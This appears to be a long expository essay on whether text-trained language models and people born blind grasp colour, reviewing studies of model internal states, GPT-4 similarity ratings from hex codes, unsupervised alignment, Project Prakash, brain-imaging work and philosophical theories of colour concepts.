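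Agreement between languages was higher than agreement with colour space. When the researchers compared the models' states for the same colours described in two languages, alignment averaged between .56 and .71 at layer 0, depending on the model, and between .29 and .56 at the last layer. They conclude that the models learn how people describe colours, which is partly the same across languages, rather than how colours look. The size of the gap is uncertain because smaller samples give higher alignment scores. Reducing the plain English descriptions to 122 roughly doubled the last-layer scores, and most of the other languages had only a few hundred descriptions. PaliGemma's agreement between languages followed much the same pattern as the text-only models', and the researchers leave open whether training on images strengthens the match with colour space.

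### Why a weak match allows accurate classification

Another result from the 2026 experiments seems to contradict all this. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier to tell warm colours from cool ones using a model's states. It was right 96.7 per cent of the time with Mistral's sixth layer, 95.0 per cent with Llama's best layer and 90.8 per cent with Qwen's.

To see how this is possible, suppose a model's state has just two numbers, one for how warm a colour is and one for how rare its name is.

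| | Warmth | Rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Crimson | 1 | 10 |
| Blue | −1 | 0 |
| Teal | −1 | 10 |

Red is 2 away from blue and 10 away from crimson, so comparing distances would show that the states are arranged quite unlike the colours. But a classifier that uses only the first number sorts all four words correctly. Real states have thousands of numbers, most of which concern grammar, topic, frequency and so on. All of these numbers affect the distances, but a trained classifier learns to ignore nearly all of them.

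*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* tested whether models' internal states place a word closer to its synonym than to a contrasting word. Most models placed "green" closer to "red" than to "verdant". "Green" and "red" are both common and fit into the same sentences, while "verdant" is rare.

The classifier's task was also easy. There were only two categories, so guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers defined the categories by hue angle in CIELAB and left out the range between 270 and 330 degrees, which contains purples and the most intense blues, where people might well disagree. Over 60 per cent of the English descriptions contain a basic colour term, and a classifier that learned to put "red", "orange" and "yellow" on one side and "green" and "blue" on the other would get most of those right. A model could pass this test without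 any information about the order of the colours within each half.

Loyola and his co-authors write that Mistral classified colours best where its alignment peaked, but in their tables alignment peaks at layer 0, not layer 6. In Llama, classification of the figurative names was more accurate in layers with higher alignment (a correlation of .70). That was one of 120 correlations the researchers calculated between measures of arrangement and performance on colour tasks, and only an eighth were statistically reliable. The arrangement of the states therefore predicts a classifier's performance only weakly.

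### Asking for similarity ratings

Psychologists can't observe people's internal states directly, so they ask people to rank cards or give ratings, which a model can also do. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of colours are, from 0 to 1. They averaged ten ratings for each pair and compared the results with people's ratings of 14 colours from a 1954 experiment. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at .84, and multidimensional scaling of GPT-4's ratings produced the colour wheel.

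However, the prompt gave the colours as hex codes, which web designers use to specify them, rather than as names. In #FF9B00, the first two characters after the # stand for the amount of red light, the next two for green and the last two for blue, each on a scale from 00 to FF, or 0 to 255 in ordinary numbers. Anyone who can subtract can therefore work out how far apart two codes are without knowing anything about colour.

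Marjieh and colleagues' 2023 preprint includes the full prompt, which gave the model three pairs with people's ratings as examples. The distances below are straight-line distances between the codes.

| Pair of codes | Distance | People's rating |
|---|---|---|
| #FF5700 and #FF9B00 | 68 | .76 |
| #B3FF00 and #00FF61 | 204 | .45 |
| #FF0000 and #00B2FF | 402 | .02 |

A straight line through the first and last rows predicts a rating of .46 for the middle row, almost exactly the rating people gave. A program with no knowledge of colour could learn this linear rule from the three examples and apply it to every other pair.

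The colour wheel can be recovered from the colour codes alone. Measured by their codes, pure red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta are each 255 from their two neighbours on the wheel, 361 from the colours two steps away and 442 from the colour opposite. A scaling program that uses only the order of these distances would place the six colours at the corners of a regular hexagon. The wheel in GPT-4's ratings is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the model learned it from what people write about colours.

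Distances calculated from colour codes correlate with people's similarity judgements even without a language model. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, the correlation was .60 for distances between red, green and blue values and .71 for CIELAB distances. GPT-4's correlation was higher, at .84, but the colours were different, so the two results are only roughly comparable. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had seen no images, and Marjieh and colleagues report only that these models' correlations for colour exceeded .6. Subtracting one colour's code values from another's might account for most of that correlation.

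The researchers recognised the problem and repeated the test on GPT-4 with other descriptions of the same colours.

| What GPT-4 received | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Hex codes | .84 |
| Colour names | .79 |
| Pictures of the two colours | .77 |
| Words that people associate with each colour | .53 |

The result for colour names is the best evidence in this group of experiments that a model's answers can reflect colour similarity structure without numbers in the prompt. However, the names were standard web colours, each with its own hex code, so GPT-4 could have recalled the codes and compared those. GPT-4 had also been trained on images as well as text. The researchers doubt that the images mattered much, because GPT-4 improved on the earlier models about as much for musical pitch as for colour, and did no better with pictures than with names. Their argument is reasonable,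 but it doesn't replace running the names-only test on a model trained only on text. The 1954 ratings are also well known, and some of them may have been in the models' training text.

The words in the last row came from people who saw each colour and typed whatever it brought to mind. GPT-4 then compared the colours using only those words. The correlation was .53, so second-hand associations of this kind carry a good deal of information about which colours are alike, though much less than names do.

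Subtracting colour codes can help a model compare colours, but not name them. Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the codes of 330 colour samples and a list of 15 names to choose from. They compared how GPT-4 and English speakers grouped the samples by name, using an index that is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for chance. GPT-4 scored .59 against English speakers, while two groups of English speakers scored between .73 and .75 against each other. GPT-4 overused "turquoise", which was its most common choice for 46 samples, compared with 15 for people. When the prompt was in Russian, it separated dark blue (*siniy*) from light blue (*goluboy*), as Russian speakers do.

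When the researchers replaced the hex codes with CIELAB coordinates, GPT-4's similarity ratings remained good but its colour naming got worse. We would expect this if the model can compare any two sets of coordinates by arithmetic but learned colour names from web pages, where hex codes are common and CIELAB coordinates are rare.

### Matching colours to concepts

A model can learn more than colour names from the hex codes in web pages. A page about blueberries may contain the codes for its blue headings and drawings, so text includes numerical information about colour that people don't hear in conversation. Kushin Mukherjee and colleagues make this point in their 2024 preprint, *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*. They gave GPT-4 the codes of 71 colours and asked how strongly it associated each with 70 concepts, from "banana" and "carrot" to "justice"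 and "sleeping".

On average, GPT-4's colour ratings for a concept correlated at .67 with people's, compared with .93 between two halves of the human group. GPT-4's correlations ranged from .08 to .93 across concepts, and were close to the human figure for "lion" but much lower for "boat". They were highest when people's associations were concentrated on a few colours. Once the researchers took this into account, it made no difference whether the concept was something one can see.

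Here the codes help less, because subtracting one from another doesn't show that lemons go with #FFFF00. But a model that has linked lemons with one yellow can work out from the digits which other colours are close to it. GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text. For five fruits, it matched people's ratings about as well as an earlier method that counts colours in photographs.

In the June 2026 version of their paper, Mukherjee and colleagues added open models from two other families and pictures of the colours. They also used GPT-4's ratings to choose colours for charts. People could tell what the colours stood for, sometimes better than with colours chosen from human ratings. The ratings are therefore useful in practice, regardless of what the model learned them from.

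A model can also be biased towards one colour, which can make its answers look better than they are. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested models on a game in which players guess a colour from a verbal clue, and some of the clues were nonsense words. Some models answered these almost at random, but many tended to choose blue. A model with this bias would seem to know the colour for "ocean" whether or not it did, and its mistakes with other real words might come from the bias rather than from having learned the wrong colour.

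### Typical colours of objects

Writers of books, like screenwriters, tend to leave out an object's typical colour. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) report that "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google Books. They asked people how often each of 521 common objects has each of the 11 basic colours, and divided the objects into those with one typical colour, those with a few, and those that can be any colour. Writers mentioned a colour in about 6 per cent of references to objects with one typical colour and 20 per cent of references to objects that can be any colour.

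Paik and colleagues tested 14 text-only models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT families by having them complete prompts such as "Most bananas are" with a colour. For objects with one typical colour, such as carrots and spinach, the best RoBERTa model chose that colour 43 per cent of the time, the best GPT-2 model 40 per cent and the best ALBERT model 34 per cent. Random guessing among 11 colours would be right 9 per cent of the time. These are best-case scores, because the researchers tried several wordings and kept the one that worked best for each object. The models' answers resembled the colours mentioned in text more than the colours people reported. CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, was also affected by what writers leave out, but less so.

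These models were small by later standards. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) tested much larger ones, including GPT-3 and PaLM, on typical colours and found that they came considerably closer to human judgements.

### Questions about how things look and feel

*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* tests colour along with other sensory knowledge. It uses text-only multiple-choice questions, such as whether burgundy, compared with red, is more orange, purple, blue or green. It compares four pairs of models, each consisting of a model trained only on text and a version with added training on images. Across questions about all the senses, the image-trained versions scored only 2.3 percentage points higher on average.

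The colour questions were difficult for people too. Graduate students correctly answered 66 per cent of those about hue, brightness and saturation, and 88 per cent of those about colours in nature. GPT-4o mini, a small model that had seen images, got 57 and 71 per cent right on a sample of the questions. After training on the remaining questions, it scored 100 and 83 per cent. A model that does so much better than sighted people on questions about hue has probably learned how the test's writers tend to answer, as well as how colours compare.

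In 2025, Xu and colleagues used prompts containing words and no codes to compare models' ratings of thousands of words with people's, including how strongly people experience a thing through each sense. The models matched people less well on sensory features than on features that don't involve the senses or movement. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see such comparisons as a way to separate what language and the senses each contribute to concepts. Mukherjee and colleagues note that the models trained on images came closer to people than those trained only on language. But the gap may not be permanent even without images, since *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites later work in which training models on some of the human ratings substantially improved their performance.

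None of this measures colour similarity. A model could rate rainbows as highly visual without any information about the order of their colours, just as people born blind correctly judge which things others know by sight.

### What it means to recover colour geometry

When researchers report that a text-trained model "recovers" the geometry of colour, they can mean that its states contain enough information for a trained map to locate colours. This is probably true for common colour words, though Abdou's map relied partly on how people had named the samples. The evidence is against the stronger claim that the states are themselves arranged like the colours. Even for basic colour terms, the alignment was about .4 at best, and it was much lower in the last layers, from which the model produces its answers.

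A model may still answer colour questions correctly when its internal states match poorly. It can combine its numbers in ways that simple distances don't capture, much as the trained classifier did, and GPT-4's ratings of colour names were good. However, GPT-4 is not clearly a text-only model, and these studies mostly tested text-only models on hex codes or examined their internal states. A text-only model's rankings of plain colour names, such as Marmor's nine, would be most comparable with the answers of people born blind.

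Training on images made little difference to how well models captured colour similarity, where researchers could check. Abdou and colleagues found no major difference with two early models trained on images or video, and GPT-4 did no better with pictures than with colour names. Images seem to have mattered more for learning the typical colours of objects, at least in the small models of 2021. Similarly, people born blind agree with sighted people more closely about which colours are alike than about the colours of animals.

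CIELAB is only a partial standard, because people also sort colours into categories with blurred edges. A dark red, for example, may count partly as red and partly as black. *Beyond Color Geometry* compared 11 image-trained models with these human categories. The two best models had an agreement of .67 with people, and about .46 after the researchers removed whatever CIELAB distances could explain. Most of the other models fell below .3 on that second measure. Two models can therefore match CIELAB about equally well and still differ in how closely they follow human colour categories. Even a perfect match in distances would not show that a model had attached the word "red" to the right place on the colour circle, because turning the whole circle leaves the distances unchanged.

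## What similarity structure leaves open

A person can know how alike any two colours are without knowing which of them is red. Suppose Marmor's nine colours were evenly spaced around the hue circle, so that the similarity of two colours depended only on how many steps apart they were. A sighted friend lays nine coloured cards in a ring and tells a blind woman how alike each pair looks, but not which colour each card is. She already knows how alike the named colours are, and tries to match each name to a card.

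| Card | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | red | orange | gold | yellow | green | turquoise | blue | purple | violet |
| Turned | yellow | green | turquoise | blue | purple | violet | red | orange | gold |
| Flipped | red | violet | purple | blue | turquoise | green | yellow | gold | orange |

All three rows fit what the friend has told her. Red and gold, for example, are two steps apart in each. There are nine ways to turn the ring, counting the one that leaves it unchanged, and nine ways to flip it, so 18 labellings fit equally well. She has still learned a great deal, because there are 362,880 ways to give nine names to nine cards. If the friend now tells her that card 1 is red, only the correct labelling and its mirror image remain, and the name of any second card would show her which is correct.

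### Swapped colours

If similarities alone can't settle which card is red, perhaps two sighted people could see colours differently without ever finding out. Locke imagined that a violet might look to one man as a marigold looks to another. Both men would have learned to call violets blue and marigolds yellow, so nothing they said would reveal the difference. Philosophers call this an inverted spectrum. But Locke's version would probably be detectable, at least if the two men's vision were otherwise normal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* explains.

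The colours people see are less symmetrical than the nine cards. Red, yellow, green and blue each have a shade that doesn't look like a mixture of other hues, whereas every orange looks both reddish and yellowish, so people would notice a turn of the circle that put orange in red's place. If the four unmixed hues are evenly spaced, only eight turns and flips leave an unmixed hue in each of their four positions.

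Lightness rules out most of those eight. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so someone with yellow and blue swapped would say the most vivid "blue" things were lighter than the most vivid "yellow" ones. The only two left are the one that changes nothing and the one that swaps red with green but keeps yellow and blue in place.

Even that swap would probably be detectable, because people can distinguish more shades between some hues than between others. The Munsell system, a standard way of arranging colours, has five evenly spaced main hues: red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Purple lies between blue and red, but no main hue lies between blue and green. Someone with red and green swapped would therefore distinguish fewer shades than other people in one part of the hue circle and more in another.

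In 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer considered what would happen if light and dark could be reversed too. Yellow could then swap with blue, as long as black swapped with white. He therefore had three candidates for an undetectable swap: red with green, yellow with blue and black with white together, or all three pairs at once. But dark yellow is brown, which looks like a different colour, while dark blue still looks blue. Justin Broackes adds in a 2007 paper that black and white can't swap because they are connected with illumination, shadow and visibility in different ways. For instance, a room gets blacker as the light fades.

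Some philosophers reply that it doesn't matter whether human colours are symmetrical. Ned Block argues that if creatures with a more symmetrical colour space are possible, their colours could be swapped undetectably. This would be enough to refute functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role in a person's thought and behaviour. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon respond that every possible colour space must be asymmetrical.

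Palmer also concluded, more generally, that behaviour can reveal how a person's colour experiences are related to one another, but not what the experiences themselves are like. He called this the isomorphism constraint. Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, denies that anyone can coherently describe two different sets of experiences with exactly the same relations. Van Gulick, in *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), accepts the constraint but points out that colour experience also depends on relations to things other than colours. Ross, in *An externalist approach to understanding color experience* (1999), objects that Palmer assumes experience depends only on what is inside the perceiver.

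Whoever is right about experience, the asymmetries matter to someone who learns about colour from words. If no rearrangement of the colours preserves all the relations between them, then a sufficiently detailed description of those relations fits only one assignment of names to looks. A woman born blind who gained her sight could in principle work out which colour was red from how all the colours she saw were related. But she would have to see many colours, because a single red card would not show her how red relates to the others. Until then, knowing that vivid yellow is lighter than vivid blue would help her very little, since "lighter" also describes how things look. It would help Mary more, because she has seen black, white and grey.

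### Matching two maps without labels

In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita and colleagues tested whether such a match is possible with real judgements. They took ratings of how different 93 colours look from 426 people with typical colour vision, and asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to rate the same colours from their hex codes. They then tried to match each model's colours to people's colours without using the labels. In outline, the method works like this:

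1. Put the differences between every pair of colours in one table for people and another for the model, and rescale both tables to run from 0 to 1.
2. Hide the labels and propose a partner in the model's table for each colour in people's table.
3. For every two colours, subtract the difference between their partners from the difference between the colours themselves, square the result, and add up all the squares.
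4. Adjust the partners to make the total smaller. Repeat from many random starting points and keep the matching with the lowest total.
5. Reveal the labels and count how many colours have themselves as partners.

Suppose there are only three colours. For people, red and orange differ by .2, orange and blue by .9, and red and blue by 1. The model has three unlabelled colours, of which A and B differ by .3, B and C by .8, and A and C by 1. If we pair red with A, orange with B and blue with C, the squared gaps between people's differences and the model's add up to .1² + .1² + 0² = .02. Swapping the partners of red and orange raises the total to .06, and swapping those of orange and blue instead raises it to 1.14. The first matching has the lowest total of all six possible. The second comes close because red and orange differ from blue by similar amounts.

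The actual method also allows a colour to be split among several partners. If *D* is people's table, *D*′ is the model's, and Γᵢₖ is the share of colour *i* that goes to colour *k*, the computer looks for the Γ that minimises

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

where the sum runs over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. This is the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between the two tables. With 93 colours there are far too many possibilities to check them all, so the researchers ran 500 searches. A colour counted as matched if its largest share went to itself.

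| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .77 | 85 of 93 (91.4%) |
| GPT-3.5 | .62 | 11 of 93 (11.8%) |
| People with red-green colour blindness | .57 | 7 of 93 (7.5%) |
| Distances between red, green and blue values | .60 | 5 of 93 (5.4%) |
| CIELAB distances | .71 | 4 of 93 (4.3%) |

Chance would match about one colour. GPT-4's result shows that the arrangement of colours in people's similarity judgements is asymmetrical enough for a computer to find the right matching, since a rotated or flipped arrangement would have matched few colours or none. GPT-3.5 did much worse, but its colours were often matched to similar ones, so it had the rough arrangement. CIELAB correlated with people's judgements almost as well as GPT-4 did but matched only four colours, so a correlation can hide large differences in detail.

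Kawakita and colleagues conclude that the models were not simply calculating distances in either colour space. But their comparison is somewhat unfair to the colour spaces because, unlike a rank correlation, it depends on the size of the differences. People and GPT-4 both used a scale from 0 to 7, on which any two very different colours get about the same rating, while distances in a colour space keep growing. CIELAB might have matched more colours if the researchers had first converted its distances to a similar scale.

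The result for GPT-4 is also weak evidence about learning from text alone, because the model was trained on images and was given hex codes. For GPT-3.5, which was trained without images, only 11 colours were matched. The researchers' computer matched the colours using both tables, which a model with only its own table could not do.

### A few colours as anchors

With the nine cards, the names of two were enough to fix the other seven. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tried something similar with text-trained models. They used 367 named colours, each with a code giving its red, green and blue values in ordinary numbers. The prompt gave the model the codes and names of 63 colours. Six were the primary and secondary colours, and the other 57 were all fairly close to one of those six, such as shades of red. The model then had to use the codes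 to name colours from elsewhere, such as navy blue.

A model might have memorised from web pages that (0, 0, 128) is navy blue. To rule this out, the researchers rotated all the codes and gave the model the new codes with the old names. A quarter turn about the blue axis, for example, gives red the code (255, 255, 0), which is normally yellow's, and gives yellow the code that is normally green's. The rotation preserves the distance between every two colours, but a model relying on memorised codes gets the names wrong. As a further check, they scrambled the codes at random, which changed the distances too. The table shows how GPT-3, the largest model they tested, did on colours that were not in the prompt.

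| | Original codes | Rotated codes | Scrambled codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| One of three answers correct | 34% | 36% | 13% |

GPT-3 did about as well with rotated codes as with the original ones, so memory can't explain its success. Its wrong answers were often close, such as "wine" for dark red. On average, its answers were 96 units from the right colour, compared with 175 for colour names picked at random. When allowed three answers per colour, the largest GPT-2 model got only 19 per cent of the original colours right, and nearly as many of the scrambled ones.

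The philosopher Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, takes this result as evidence that such models use learned structure and do not merely look answers up. But Patel and Pavlick counted an answer as correct if it contained any part of the right name, so "red" was correct for "deep tuscan red". Under this scoring, a simpler program that knew nothing about colour words would often be right if it found the nearest code in the prompt and copied its name. It would do equally well after a rotation and badly when the codes were scrambled.

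A stricter count, which accepted only the complete name, provides better evidence. The scores were lower but followed the same pattern. Copying from the prompt would hardly ever produce the full name of a colour that wasn't in it, so GPT-3 must sometimes have combined the codes with what it had learned about colour names. For example, if it had learned that violet is a bluish purple, and the prompt gave codes for blue and purple, it could work out roughly which codes are violet.

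A few anchors can in principle connect a whole set of colour words to something outside language, but GPT-3 needed 63 and still missed about two-thirds of the new colours, even with three attempts at each. This was partly because its knowledge of colour similarity was rough, and partly because 367 names are much harder to tell apart than nine. The anchors were also numerical codes, not the colours' appearance. With a camera that reported the right codes, GPT-3 could have named some of the colours in front of it, much as a blind person can with a talking colour detector.

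### Seeing for the first time

Marmor noted that people born blind have no means of picking out instances of the colours they can name. If surgery gave sight to someone who already knew the hue circle, testing her could show how much that knowledge helped her identify colours.

The closest evidence comes from Project Prakash, which treats children in India who are blind from cataracts and other reversible conditions, according to the National Eye Institute's *Project Prakash enlightens our understanding of vision*. In 2011, Richard Held and colleagues used the project to test a question William Molyneux put to Locke in 1688, whether someone born blind who gained sight would recognise by eye the shapes she already knew by touch. At first, the newly sighted children could not match what they saw to what they had felt. But Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See, Do They Know What They’re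 Looking At?* reports that on a later test they recognised an object they had touched about 80 per cent of the time. The neuroscientist Alvaro Pascual-Leone thinks the change came too quickly for the brain to have rewired itself much, and that the children therefore did not start from nothing.

Some visual abilities don't take practice. Medical Xpress' *After lifetime of blindness, newly sighted can immediately identify human locomotion* (2022) describes another Project Prakash experiment, in which newly sighted people immediately recognised human movement, but not animal movement.

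Naming colours should be even harder, because colour has no counterpart in touch. If knowing a shape by touch was not at first enough to recognise it by sight, knowing about red from conversation is unlikely to be enough to recognise red.

No published experiment seems to have asked newly sighted people to name colours the first time they saw them. The best-known research on how they see colour, published in *Science* in May 2024, tested how they recognise objects. According to the National Eye Institute's *Study explains why brain can robustly recognize images even without color*, children with normal sight recognised objects equally well in colour and in black and white, but children whose cataracts had been removed did much worse without colour. The researchers' explanation, reported in The Hindu's *Brains that don’t see in greyscale first over-rely on colours* (2024), is that babies see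 mostly in black and white until about four months old and so learn to use other clues, while children who gain sight later see colour from the start and come to depend on it. These children evidently see and use colours, but the experiment doesn't show whether what they had heard about colours helped them learn the names.

An experiment like Patel and Pavlick's could test this. The experimenters could show a newly sighted girl which card is red and which is yellow, then ask her to find the orange one. If she already knew that orange lies between red and yellow, and could see which card looked like both, she could find it. If she knew only that some colours are warm and others cool, as many people born blind do, she would probably have to guess among several cards. The experimenters would have to check that she had not seen colours before the operation, because cataracts can let some light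 through.

She might also find her own anchors if she knew the colours of things. If she had heard that bananas are yellow, she could pick one up, recognise it by touch and see what yellow looks like. Her knowledge of object colours would then matter as much as her knowledge of the hue circle. But many people born blind don't know that bananas are yellow, and a wrong anchor would shift or flip the names she gave to many other colours.

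### Colour knowledge in the brain

Brain scans suggest that sighted people store some of what they know about colour in a form that people born blind lack. In *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018) scanned 12 people born blind and 14 sighted people while presenting them with words. Some words named things people can perceive only by sight, such as "red", "rainbow" and "island", while others named similar things that blind people can perceive through other senses, such as "square", "rain" and "beach". The study also included words for ordinary objects, such as cups, and abstract ideas, such as freedom.

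An upper part of the left anterior temporal lobe responded more to abstract words than to words for ordinary objects in both blind and sighted people. In people born blind, but not in sighted people, part of this area also responded more to words like "rainbow" than to words like "rain". Alfonso Caramazza, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that blind people learn about red the way other people learn about quarks or justice, from descriptions and from how others use the words.

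However, a neighbouring area, further to the side, responded more to words like "freedom" than to words like "red" or "rainbow", which name things one could point to. Blind people's brains apparently distinguish things only sighted people can perceive from things nobody can. The researchers analysed colour words together with words like "island" and "rainbow", so the results are less specific to colour than they may seem.

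Wang, Men and colleagues (2020), in *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, found that the upper left anterior temporal lobe carried information about the colours of objects in both sighted people and people born blind, while the visual cortex did so only in the sighted. They conclude that sighted people have two forms of this knowledge, one from the senses and one from language and reasoning, and that people born blind have only the second. Bottini and colleagues' scans of people listening to pairs of colour words suggest a similar division for knowledge of colour similarity.

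Ostarek and Bottini consider whether blind people understand each colour by privately associating it with a sound, like the blind man's trumpet, or some other sensation. If so, colour knowledge should involve the brain areas that process those sensations. These scans instead point to areas that process language and abstract ideas, though they can't rule out private associations in some individuals.

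The division may not hold for everything people normally learn about by sight. Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2024), in *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, scanned 21 people born blind and 22 sighted people as they judged the similarity of words. They did not find that sighted people had a separate visual form of knowledge for animals or for verbs such as "sparkle". Colour may be different because no other sense can detect it, or the task may have given sighted people less reason to picture what they heard.

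The two forms also don't seem to work independently in sighted people. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection*, studied 33 people whose strokes were mostly outside the visual areas that deal with colour. The patients looked at grey pictures of fruit and vegetables and judged whether each was normally red. The more a stroke had damaged the connection between those visual areas and the language area in the left anterior temporal lobe, the less clearly the visual areas distinguished fruit and vegetables by their usual colours. Patients with more damage to the connection also did worse on tests of object-colour knowledge, including one that didn't use colour words. Yet all 33 had correctly matched the word "red" to a red patch.

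## What it takes to have a colour concept

Nobody born blind can match the word "red" to a red patch by looking, however much she knows about red. Some philosophers conclude that she lacks the concept of red. Others think she has the concept and lacks only one way of applying it. The experiments with people born blind suggest an argument for the second view:

1. To have a concept is to be able to think and reason with it.
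2. Some people born blind can think and reason with the concept of red.
3. So some people born blind have the concept of red.
4. Nobody born blind has ever had the experience of something looking red.
5. So a person can have the concept of red without having had that experience.

The argument needs only one such person, so it doesn't matter that people born blind vary widely in what they know about colour. Hardly anyone disputes the fourth premise, but the first two are less secure.

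### Thinking about red

In this debate, a concept is a component of thought. The belief that tomatoes are red, for example, contains the concepts of tomato and red. Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, distinguishes a concept of something from a conception of it, which is everything a person believes about it. A blind person who thinks polar bears are black has a mistaken conception of polar bears, but her mistake doesn't show that she lacks the concept of black. Poor knowledge of objects' colours is therefore only weak evidence against the second premise.

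Some philosophers think that having a concept requires only the thinking in the first premise, not the reasoning. According to Fodor (2004), to have the concept of a dog is to be able to think about dogs as such, whatever else a person knows or can do. Fodor was opposing the common view in psychology that knowing what a word means involves being able to tell the things it applies to from everything else. If Fodor is right, a blind person who can think that tomatoes are red already has the concept of red, and her test scores matter only as evidence that she is thinking about red and not about something else.

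But one can still doubt that blind people think about red "as such". Someone can think about red as the colour of stop signs without thinking of it as red. A sceptic could accept every experimental result and still say that blind people reason with a different concept, "the colour that sighted people call red". More verbal tests could not settle this, because both concepts lead to the same answers.

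The three kinds of colour knowledge also support the second premise to different degrees. People born blind come closest to the sighted in their causal understanding of colour, but a person can understand why stop signs are all the same colour without knowing whether they are red or green. Causal understanding is therefore good evidence that she has the general concept of colour, but much weaker evidence that she has separate concepts of red and green. Knowledge of colour similarity is better evidence for those, so the second premise is fairly safe for the blind students who did best in Marmor's experiment. Whether it holds for someone who knows only that red is a warm colour depends on how much having a concept requires.

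### A role in reasoning

According to inferential-role theories, a person has the concept of red if she has a mental representation that she uses to make roughly the same inferences that other people make with theirs. From "it's scarlet" she infers that it is red, from "it's red" that it has a colour, and from "it's red all over" that it isn't green all over. The philosopher Robert Brandom supports this kind of view with the example of a parrot trained to say "that's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may sort red things as accurately as a person does, but it draws no conclusions from what it says, so we hesitate to credit it with the concept.

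Sighted people, late-blind people and at least some people born blind pass this test. It is hard to say how many of the usual inferences a person must make to have the concept. If she had to make all of them, hardly any two people would share a concept, since everyone's beliefs differ somewhat.

Gilbert Harman, whom Ball quotes, agrees that a concept's function makes it the concept it is, but he considers perception a crucial part of that function. To have the full concept of something's being red, a person must be disposed to apply it "as the natural and immediate consequence of seeing something red". Harman concludes that a blind person lacks the full concept. She can infer other things from the belief that something is red, but she can't form that belief by looking.

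Whether a text-trained model has a colour concept depends partly on how it produces its answers. Yetman proposes that an internal state represents something if it meets four conditions. The state must carry information about the thing, and the system must be able to use that information. Using it must enable behaviour that holds up when circumstances change a little, and the state must help cause that behaviour. A street map of Toronto carries information about the city, but a person who could use the map only to soak up spilled milk could not use that information.

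The linear maps that recover colour coordinates from a model's states test only whether those states carry information about colour. To test the other conditions, researchers could make a model's state for "orange" more like its state for "blue" and see whether the model's answers about orange change to match. Yetman argues that models use representations in some tasks, but leaves open whether these are concepts and whether they represent the world or only features of text.

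### Recognising red

Christopher Peacocke's theory, set out in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), makes recognition part of having a colour concept. In simplified form, a person has the concept of red only if she is disposed to judge that an object she sees is red when it looks a certain way to her, in conditions she takes to be normal, and for the reason that it looks that way. A further clause covers objects she isn't looking at. Peacocke calls this look "red′" to avoid using the concept of red in explaining what it takes to have it. In Yates' version, red′ is whatever character our visual experiences have when we look at ripe tomatoes.

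Peacocke's theory can explain how the concept of red differs from other concepts that apply to exactly the same things. A physicist could invent a word for all the surfaces whose reflected light makes them look red, and a student could understand the definition and still wonder whether those surfaces are red. On this theory, the concept of red differs because the way a thing looks is itself a reason to apply it.

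The condition concerns what a person would judge if things looked red to her. A late-blind person presumably meets it, because she would still call things red if they looked red to her again, even though she can no longer pick them out by sight. A person born blind probably fails it, because if surgery gave her sight, she would not at first know which of the colours she saw was red. A text-trained model fails it because it has no visual experience.

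Fodor argued in the 1990s that no concept, not even red, depends on recognition. Anyone who has the concepts of a pet and a fish can think about pet fish. If recognition were part of having a concept, Fodor thought, anyone who could recognise pets and fish should also be able to recognise pet fish. But someone good at recognising typical pets and typical fish might still fail to recognise a goldfish as a typical pet fish. Those who disagree with Fodor can reply that only simple concepts such as red depend on recognition, and that thinking about red cars takes no extra skill at recognising them.

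Peacocke's theory is also less restrictive about blind people's colour beliefs than it first appears. Peacocke allows that we can correctly describe someone as having a belief that involves a concept she only partly grasps, when she relies on other speakers for the rest. A person born blind can therefore believe that tomatoes are red without fully possessing the concept of red.

### Borrowing a concept from other speakers

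In 1979 Tyler Burge described a man who has arthritis and comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints. But he does seem to believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, and he could not believe this without the concept of arthritis. Hilary Putnam had made a similar point about trees. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet he could believe that there were elms in the park.

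A person has what philosophers call deferential possession of a concept if she thinks with the word for it and lets other people's use of the word, especially experts' use, determine what it applies to.

Ball repeats three of Burge's replies to the objection that Burge's patient has a concept of his own, of an imaginary disease called "tharthritis" that can occur in thighs as well as joints. First, even if the patient had this private concept, he could also have the ordinary one. Second, if he had only the private one, he and his doctor could not agree that he has arthritis in his ankles. Third, if he had been thinking of tharthritis, he ought to respond to the doctor's correction by saying that he was right and the doctor was quibbling about words, but in fact he would accept that he had been wrong.

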